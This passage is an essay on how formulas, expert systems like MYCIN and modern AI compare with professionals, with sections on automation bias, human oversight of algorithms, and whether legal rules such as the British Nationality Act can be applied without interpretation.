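MYCIN always gave the same answer when given the same facts, which made it a formal procedure in Meehl's sense, although it was not a statistical formula. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes its best-known test. A doctor who didn't know how the program worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Yu and colleagues added the treatment the patients had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated every prescription without knowing who had written it or that one prescriber was a computer.

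| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%. The treating doctors missed nothing, partly because they prescribed more. In six cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

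MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so the test shows that it was about as good as the specialists, not that it was better. The test had only ten cases, and because they were chosen for difficulty, the results reveal little about how MYCIN would do on ordinary ones. The raters also disagreed with each other. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the raters prescribed penicillin alone, but the other four raters marked this as unacceptable because they wanted a second drug as well. A rating therefore partly measured whether a prescription matched the rater's own habits. Even so, it is a good result for a program that critics expected to be no more than competent.

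MYCIN never reached routine use, for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, its builders explain that most physicians were content with how they already chose antibiotics. A doctor who wanted advice would have had to find a terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that were already stored on another Stanford computer. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour or more. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the builders wanted to work on new problems. They don't list legal liability, a common explanation for the failure of such programs.

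Their next program, ONCOCIN, advised on cancer drugs and replaced a form that doctors already had to fill in. Using it took a doctor five to seven minutes, and Stanford's cancer clinic began limited use of it in 1981.

MYCIN's rules also went out of date within about five years, as new antibiotics arrived. Recht makes a similar complaint about statistical risk scores in medicine, some of which go unchanged for decades although they lose their accuracy within years. A formula that once beat the experts in a test may no longer do so.

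### AI systems against professionals

The comparisons have become more lopsided since then. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built a benchmark from 304 difficult cases in a medical journal. The doctor or program starts with a short description and must ask questions and order tests. Microsoft's system, running on OpenAI's o3 model, reached the right diagnosis in about 80% of cases, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists facing rare diseases, and they couldn't look anything up or ask a colleague, so the gap would be much smaller in a real clinic.

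In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave an earlier OpenAI model the records of fewer than 80 real patients at a Boston emergency department. With only the information available on arrival, the model named the right diagnosis or one very close to it about two thirds of the time, while two experienced doctors did so about half the time.

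In both cases, as in MYCIN's test, somebody else had already examined the patient. Tao Tu and colleagues at Google partly addressed this in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025) by having their system, AMIE, question the patients itself. The patients were actors who typed their answers. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than those of 20 primary-care doctors, and specialists who read the conversations rated it higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation. Most doctors don't work by typing to strangers, and the test involved no physical examination. But asking the next sensible question is a large part of reading a situation, and AMIE did it well.

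OpenAI's GDPval (2025) covers a wider range of work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing plan. Others in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. In the first round, the best model equalled or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, a newer OpenAI model did so in about 71%.

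GDPval and Epoch's test measure different things, which may be why these figures seem to conflict with Epoch's finding that no model met the standard it sets for its employees. In GDPval, a professional had already written out the task and gathered the relevant files, and the model only had to match another person's attempt. Epoch's tasks left more for the model to work out, and failing any important requirement counted against it. The results are consistent if models are now very good at well-described professional tasks but less reliable when part of the job is to notice what the description leaves out.

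### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to relying on formulas. In his example, a sociologist's formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anybody sensible would now ignore the formula. It leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many rare facts, and together they may affect quite a lot of people.

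The moon over Norway was one such fact, and the dehydration that MYCIN ignored in a patient with cholera was another. Dawes recalled a veterans' hospital that stopped using a formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis because the formula made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who did better overall.

Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians who depart from a formula are wrong at least as often as they are right. Clinicians and the formula are equally accurate when they make the same prediction, so if clinicians were usually right when they disagreed with it, they would be more accurate overall, and they aren't. Clinicians remember the formula's mistakes that they could have prevented and forget the mistakes they would have added by overruling it. Grove and Meehl also point out that a broken leg is an unusually clear exception, since anyone can see the cast and everyone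 knows what it prevents. When a parole officer feels that a prisoner has changed, both the change and its effect on reoffending are uncertain.

Grove and Meehl concede one gap in this argument. Many departures from the rules come from inconsistency like the tutor's, rather than from a deliberate decision to make an exception. These could hide a smaller number of good exceptions, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two.

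Economists have since studied people who knew a formula's recommendation and overruled it. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li looked at 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still pick applicants with lower scores over those with higher ones, and those who did this more often ended up with workers who left sooner. The economists found no sign in the output data they had that these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for better work.

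Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). The judges saw a recommendation based on a risk score and could overrule it. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had picked the exceptions at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and to react less to dramatic recent events.

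So some people can spot broken legs, and a court that forbade all exceptions would lose what they know. But a judge's confidence doesn't show whether he or she is one of them. To find out, the court would have to keep records and count how often each judge's exceptions prove right. Meehl had recommended this kind of counting, and wrote at the end of his book that "always the actuary will have the final word."

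### Outcomes that nobody sees

Counting mistakes is hard because a decision often determines whether anyone learns the result. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court.

Dawes's figure for the Oregon committee has this problem. It covers only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted, so it would not reflect any skill the committee had at rejecting hopeless applicants. The admitted students had presumably all impressed the committee, so their ratings varied less, which would tend to lower the correlation. The same restriction affected Dawes's formula, but probably less, because the committee had not selected anyone by the formula's score. In a sample of 23, a measured correlation of 0.19 is also compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.55. The example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests,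 but Dawes's general conclusion rests on much more than this example.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly got round the difficulty in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of several hundred thousand bail decisions in New York City. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour after release was therefore on record, and had an algorithm choose which of them to jail until it had picked as many as a stricter judge would have jailed. They could then compare its choices with the stricter judge's.

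The algorithm did much better than the judges. The researchers estimated that using it could mean up to 25% less crime by defendants awaiting trial with no more people jailed, or up to 42% fewer people jailed with no more crime. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. These estimates depend partly on assuming that the people judges jailed would have behaved like similar people whom they released. The method also can't test defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. But hidden differences between jailed and released defendants would have to be very large to remove the algorithm's advantage.

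### Predicting and deciding

Another reply is that professionals have to act, and a prediction doesn't tell them what to do. Grove and Meehl call this a fallacy. People choose a treatment because they expect it to make a good outcome more likely, so they are relying on a prediction whether they admit it or not.

A doctor needs to predict what would happen under each possible treatment, but a formula fitted to past records predicts outcomes under the treatments patients actually received. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The records did show this, because hospitals treated such patients as emergencies, often in intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, some of them would have died. Doctors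 spotted the problem because they knew that patients with asthma received this extra care.

Someone also has to decide which outcomes count. A New York bail judge may release a woman with a fairly high risk of missing her court date because she is the only person looking after two small children. If she fails to appear, her release counts as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether judges were pursuing other aims, such as racial equality, and found that the algorithm could serve those too, but they couldn't check for reasons that no one had written down. Recht argues more broadly that people in these jobs often consider benefits that an actuarial score leaves out, and that the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average.

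Choosing the wrong thing to predict can do more harm than predicting it inaccurately. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from about 18% to 47%.

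Dawes acknowledged how much his formulas depended on people, who had to choose the facts and know whether each one counted for or against an outcome. His favourite practical example was a dispute in Denver in 1974 over which bullets the police should use. Two researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then had ballistics experts rate each bullet on its power to stop someone shooting back, its risk of serious injury and its danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each of these mattered, so the researchers weighted all three equally. The bullet chosen this way stopped people more effectively than the old one and injured them less, and everyone accepted it.

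This was a clear improvement on arguing about bullets in general. But the risk of injury and the danger to bystanders rose and fall almost exactly together, so equal weights in effect counted harm twice and the safety of police officers once. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were not plainly worse than some other bullet, and any set of weights would have picked one of those. Arithmetic could narrow the choice to these eight, but the weights, which nobody had voted for, decided which one the city's police would fire.

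## Can a person who checks the computer's advice keep control of the decision?

When hospitals, courts and welfare offices use a formula, it usually recommends a decision and a person makes it. The hope is that the formula will be consistent and the person will notice unusual facts it leaves out. MYCIN's builders intended the same arrangement, and the doctor could always reject the program's advice. But people may be much worse at checking an answer than at working one out.

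### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out most of the reasons in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where a computer runs the process and an operator watches in case something goes wrong. Designers automate such work partly because they think operators make too many mistakes. Yet they rely on the same operators to supervise the machine and to do whatever tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

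Operators also lose skills they don't use. Someone who once ran a plant well by hand may be a beginner again after months of watching a screen, and has to take over when the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge mentions that operators who controlled a process by hand would come in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

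Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge also wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," and her reasoning applies just as well to decisions on paper. A firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, using more information and more exact criteria. The operator can't repeat its reasoning in the time available and can only ask whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve it.

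This is a little too strong, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it, and a doctor reading a recommendation usually has more time than someone in charge of a reactor. But she also foresaw a problem that would take a generation to appear, because the people supervising the first automated plants had learned the work by hand and their successors would not have. She suggested letting operators run the plant themselves for part of each shift. She thought the operators of the most successful systems might need the most training, because they would so rarely have to step in.

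### The arithmetic of overriding

Whether a person's corrections help depends on a simple sum:

change in accuracy = share of cases overridden × (person's accuracy on those cases − machine's accuracy on those cases)

Suppose a program recommends whether to pay each of 1,000 benefit claims and is right about 900 of them. An official overrides it in 100 cases and is right in 40. Since the only options are to pay or refuse, the program was right in the other 60. The overrides therefore correct 40 errors and introduce 60, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88%.

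This official is rather good at spotting errors. If she had overridden 100 claims at random, she would have corrected only about ten of the program's mistakes, and accuracy would have dropped to 82%. She corrected four times as many and still lowered accuracy, because with two possible answers, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. That is harder to achieve with a better program. If the program is right about 990 of 1,000 claims, an official who corrects all ten errors will still lower accuracy if she also reverses more than ten correct decisions.

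The test is easier to pass when there are more than two possible answers, because the person and the program can both be wrong in the same case. Suppose a doctor overrides the program in 100 of 1,000 diagnoses. If the doctor is right in 40 of those cases, the program is right in 30, and both are wrong in the other 30, the overrides raise accuracy by one percentage point.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. If each of the official's 40 corrections saves a family from eviction, and each of her 60 mistakes pays a small sum to someone who wasn't entitled to it, the office may well prefer 88% accuracy. If she never overrides the program, the formula gives exactly the program's accuracy, because she only signs off on its advice.

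### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite evidence to the contrary. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested for it in a simple flight simulator. Half of their 80 student volunteers had an automated aid and half did not. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students kept a target centred with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. The aid announced these events and told the students what to do. Those who had the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

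The eight flights included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

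They did this even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. They still handled more of the 100 events correctly than the unaided group, about 89 compared with 84, because the aid helped so much with the ordinary ones. The experiment is good evidence that people who can check, and know that they should, often don't, but it is poor evidence that aids make people perform worse.

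Doctors make similar mistakes, though they have more reason to be careful than students working for course credit. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI system's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, and their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91%.

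No group in this trial worked without AI, so we can't tell from it whether the doctors would have done better on their own. The advice was also wrong far more often than a good system's would be. This might have made the result worse than it would be in ordinary practice, although a doctor who meets an error only once a month has less reason to look for one.

Experience seems to give people some protection against wrong advice from a computer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, includes a mammography experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the AI system suggested the correct category. When it suggested a wrong one, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

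People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the United States Military Academy with members of the public. Participants made an identification and then saw a recommendation, which sometimes contradicted them. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and doctors who could not scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Most of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm did no better than the algorithm.

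The timing of the advice may explain part of the difference. The Academy's participants had already given an answer when the advice arrived, so accepting it meant admitting a mistake. In the flight simulator, the aid usually gave its advice before the student had formed a view. If so, requiring people to decide before they see the advice will reduce automation bias, but it will also lead them to reject more good advice.

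### Combining people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.23. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

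Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, because few experiments had tested the AI alone.

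The override formula suggests why it matters whether the person or the AI is better overall. When the AI is better, there are relatively few cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong, and the person has to recognise them. A person who is better than the AI usually knows enough to recognise its bad advice.

The comparison with the better of the two is demanding, because which one is better is known only after the results are in, and a hospital has to choose a system before then. The experiments also varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good system makes it safer.

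The later analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work. One example, which Sánchez also reviews, is a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women. The AI system marked suspicious areas and helped decide which scans needed two radiologists instead of one. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with this arrangement and 5.0 with the usual two readers, and their reading work fell by 44%. They still examined the scans themselves rather than just approving a finished answer.

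### Screeners who noticed the errors

A software fault in Pennsylvania produced some of the best evidence that people can catch a program's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where screeners decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that turned hundreds of items from public records into a risk score between 1 and 20. If the program put a child's risk of being removed from home at 18 or more, the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

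The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of the real values, so the program had shown screeners some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done. The screeners' decisions had changed after the program was introduced, so they hadn't ignored it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

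They could do this because, besides the score, they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, points out that the records still showed the correct history where the program had miscalculated it. Screeners also sent some low-scoring cases for investigation based on their experience and what they had learned elsewhere.

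Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study provides less evidence about large errors. A score counted as wrong only if it differed from the one the program should have displayed. Correctly calculated scores can also mislead, and the study wasn't designed to test whether screeners noticed when they did. The screeners probably also had the advantage that Bainbridge described, because the program was new and many of them must have learned the job without it.

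An experiment on skin disease fits this explanation. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, wrong advice did not mislead primary-care clinicians, while people without medical training deferred to the system whether it was right or wrong. The untrained participants found vague explanations more convincing. The clinicians did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. But Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains in experiments where the AI gave explanations, so it isn't clear whether explanations help people check the advice.

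### Do doctors get worse when the AI is switched off?

If people catch the computer's errors because they know the job, it matters whether they keep that knowledge. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

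*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, which introduced an AI system in late 2021 and used it only on certain days. The 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the system arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In roughly the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI. The estimated fall is six points, with a range of uncertainty from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

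Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had to look for adenomas without AI. This would be a change of habit more than a loss of skill, and might be easier to reverse. The doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas in three months, because they had decades of experience and were still doing nearly half their examinations without AI.

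Something else may also have changed, because even on days when the system was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the old unaided rate, although that gap could be due to chance. Poland had also suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed about the same.

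Other studies have not found a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this rise almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor had done each examination. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the result for this group is rather uncertain.

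Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline over three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomed the result but noted that the team included developers of the system. A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out a more worrying pattern in the same data. Without the AI, doctors had found larger adenomas more often and cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the system distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, the AI does harm while it is in use, and the usual measure of quality does not show it.

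The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse at working alone is therefore weak so far. But none of these studies followed doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI from the beginning, the group Bainbridge's argument is about.

### Green's objection to human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's individual decisions. Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. Second, because the policies assume that people can, a government may adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend, on the grounds that an official will catch its mistakes.

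The official then takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green worries that an agency and its supplier will blame a clerk who had three minutes to spot a fault that they had missed in months of testing, whereas Winograd worried about clerks who blame the rules.

Green wants to keep a person involved in the decision, but he proposes that an agency should first explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the explanation and evidence before the agency could use the system. If an algorithm violates people's rights or can't be trusted, he thinks no amount of checking by officials should make it acceptable.

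A defender of human oversight could point to the Allegheny screeners, who did what Green says people can't reliably do. The alternative to an official with a program may also be an official without one, and people on average do better with AI than alone. These replies weaken Green's general claim about what people can do, but not his proposal. Under it, Allegheny County could have offered its screeners' record as evidence, and an agency with no such record would have to collect some.

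Besides catching errors, officials can listen to a claimant, explain a refusal and take responsibility for it, and someone might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy in return. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but only if that person can change the result. A claimant gains little from explaining her circumstances to an official who has to approve the computer's recommendation.

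Green's alternative also relies on people checking something they did not build, and a council committee can approve a report as carelessly as a clerk approves a score. But the committee looks at thousands of decisions together, so it can see, for instance, that the program refuses twice as many claims from one district as from another. Even a careful clerk can't see this from one file.

### What the person checking needs

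An official who has to clear 120 claims in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, and agreeing with the program may take one click. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on the task. An office can at least make disagreeing as quick as agreeing and give officials enough time to open the file.

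People who check the computer's advice also need information that doesn't come from the program. The Allegheny screeners had information from the phone call and the records. Someone who sees only a score, or a summary written by the same system, can judge whether it seems plausible but can't check whether it is correct.

Another program can supply some of this information. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in half the cases. Some of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, calculated from the ratings of three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. This is a useful improvement, but they relied on three more programs to judge when to doubt the first,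 and the light will still be green if all the models make the same mistake.

Authority means being able to change the result without suffering for it. A rule that requires a written reason for every override, but none for agreeing, pushes people towards agreeing even if their formal powers are unlimited. The person checking also needs a way to report faults in the program and have someone fix them, because a screener who only corrects wrong scores leaves the fault in place for the next family.

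Practice is the most demanding condition. An office could hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases until the official has decided. This would keep her skill in use, and comparing her decisions with the program's and with what happened later would give the office some of the figures for the override formula. Bainbridge warned against the less demanding method of making the machine fail on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Where the program is better than the person, practising without it means accepting some worse decisions. A hospital whose system is right 99 times in 100 would have to let doctors work unaided on patients whom the system might have diagnosed better, so that the doctors can recognise the one case in 100 that it gets wrong.

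## Can legal and administrative rules be applied without interpretation?

MYCIN's builders spent years getting rules from doctors, but an immigration or benefits office already has its rules in print. Their drafters wanted different officials to reach the same answer on the same case. If there are any decisions a computer can make from rules alone, they should include who is a citizen and how much benefit a person is due.

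### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers argued about whether rules can be applied without interpretation long before they had computers. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, imagined a rule against vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less obvious whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he used "open texture" to mean that general words leave some cases unsettled, however carefully a rule is drafted. The chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* treats this as a limit of language, so it also affects rules outside the law.

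Logic can't settle the doubtful cases. A park keeper can use it to work out what follows if an electric scooter is a vehicle, but not to decide whether it is one. Hart wrote that "someone must take the responsibility of deciding", and Winograd later found something close to this responsibility missing from expert systems.

Hart was partly answering the American legal realists, who he thought had studied so many difficult appeals that they underestimated how often the law is clear. If most cases belong to the core, where the law is clear, a program could decide those and send the rest to a person.

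Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, objected that even the core depends on what a rule is for. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Everyone would call the truck a vehicle, but a ban on vehicles meant to keep the park quiet and safe has little to do with it. A commentary on Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, adds the example of a baby stroller. The rule's wording seems to exclude it, but nobody notices a problem because the purpose is so obvious.

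Fuller's objection poses a serious problem for the programmer. A program can refer doubtful cases to a person only if it can identify them as doubtful, and the truck is a clear case under the program's own definitions.

One possible answer is to keep the truck out of the park. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, argues that Hart and Fuller were really disagreeing about how formal law should be, and that legal systems can differ in this. A town might prefer to follow the words of a rule even when the result is silly, because it doesn't trust park keepers to decide what the rule is for. The patriots could then ask the council for an exemption. Schauer's later paper, *On the Open Texture of Law*, denies that legal rules must always be open to unforeseen exceptions. If he is right, officials or computers can apply many rules without considering their purpose, and the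 public has to decide whether the gain in predictability is worth the occasional absurd result.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

In 1983 a group at Imperial College London tried to turn a real statute into a computer program. Its leader, Robert Kowalski, was a founder of logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical statements from which the computer draws conclusions. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) explains that the Act suited the experiment because it was fairly self-contained and so new that no court decisions had yet complicated it. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. By December, about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship were running on a small computer. The complete Act would have needed about 500 rules.

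Section 1(1) deals with people who become citizens at birth. In plain if-then form it runs roughly as follows, with the words that a person may still have to interpret in bold:

- If someone was born in the United Kingdom,
- and was born on or after 1 January 1983, when the Act came into force,
- and on that date had a **parent** who was a British citizen or was **settled** in the United Kingdom,
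- then he or she is a British citizen.

The Act defines "settled" as, roughly, ordinarily resident in the country with no time limit on one's stay under immigration law. The programmers could replace the word with its definition, but somebody still had to decide whether a mother who had spent most of the past two years working in Dubai was "ordinarily resident". "Parent" was also difficult, because at the time a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, and a later marriage could make a child legitimate. The program therefore had to determine who was a parent on a particular date.

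Like MYCIN, the program reasoned backwards from the conclusion and asked the user for whatever it couldn't work out. In one printed session, the user wants to know whether a boy called Peter is a citizen through his father, William. One of the program's questions is whether William had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. The user's answer, "yes", is a legal conclusion about another complicated statute.

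Sergot and colleagues left vague conditions in the program's answer, so it could conclude that Peter was a citizen if he was of good character. They treated official discretion similarly. Where the Secretary of State could extend a time limit from twelve months to six years, they wrote one rule for the usual limit and another that applied only if the Secretary of State had agreed to the extension.

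Their hardest problem was missing information. Under section 1(2), a newborn baby found abandoned in the country counts as the child of a citizen or settled person unless someone shows otherwise. But when a rule contained the word "not", the program normally treated anything it couldn't prove as false, an assumption that COHUBICOL, a research project on computing and law, also points out. If nobody knows who the baby's parents are, the program can't prove that either was a citizen or settled. It would conclude that neither was and refuse the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of what Parliament intended. The team noticed this and had the program ask the user instead.

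The computer scientists also had to choose the date on which such a baby became a citizen. The Act's wording pointed to the date of birth, but nobody would know exactly when that was, so they used the day the baby was found. This was sensible, but it meant that they had made a small piece of law themselves.

The work also exposed a gap in the Act, which had no provision for cases where the parents later turned up and neither was a citizen or settled. When the team demonstrated the program in January 1984, Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act remarked that such a program could help people write legislation. This may have been the program's best use, because a drafter who finds an ambiguity can still remove it.

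### Leith's attack and the defence

Philip Leith started a doctorate on legal expert systems around 1981 and soon lost faith in them. In *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986), he accused the Imperial College team of a "muddled view of the legal process". In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010), he repeats his main charge, that the team mistook law for a fixed set of rules. He describes law as a contest in which each side offers its own account of the facts and its own reading of the words, and the outcome depends on who argues what before which judge. He partly blames Hart, whose idea of a settled core had persuaded many lawyers that the programmers were right about the law.

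Leith's evidence comes from interviews he and John Morison did with barristers. The barristers valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of legal rules, and one thought success in almost every case depended on the judge. Leith finds it ludicrous to imagine two advocates waving rival printouts in court.

But barristers see an unrepresentative selection of disputes. Schauer quotes the American lawyer Karl Llewellyn, who compared the place of litigated cases among all disputes to that of "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" in normal life. Most people born in Britain to British parents never need a lawyer to prove their citizenship. One of Leith's own interviews provides a partial answer. A barrister who worked on alcohol licensing told him that courts had by then defined every word of the statute, because businesses with money at stake would fight over the smallest point. Some cases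 may therefore look clear only because the people involved couldn't afford to dispute them.

Sergot and colleagues wanted to apply written rules mechanically to individual cases. They had stated that they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning in general, which they considered a much harder problem. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist who had worked at the Department of Health and Social Security, gave a fuller defence in *Legal Theory and Legal KBS* (1994), a reply to the legal philosopher Robert Moles, whose objection was similar to Leith's. Bench-Capon pointed out that a "rule" in a program only allows the program to draw a conclusion and doesn't bind a judge. If the program asks whether a claimant is resident in the country, answering "yes" involves a separate legal decision. A judge has the authority to make that decision, while an adviser using the program can only predict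 what the judge will decide.

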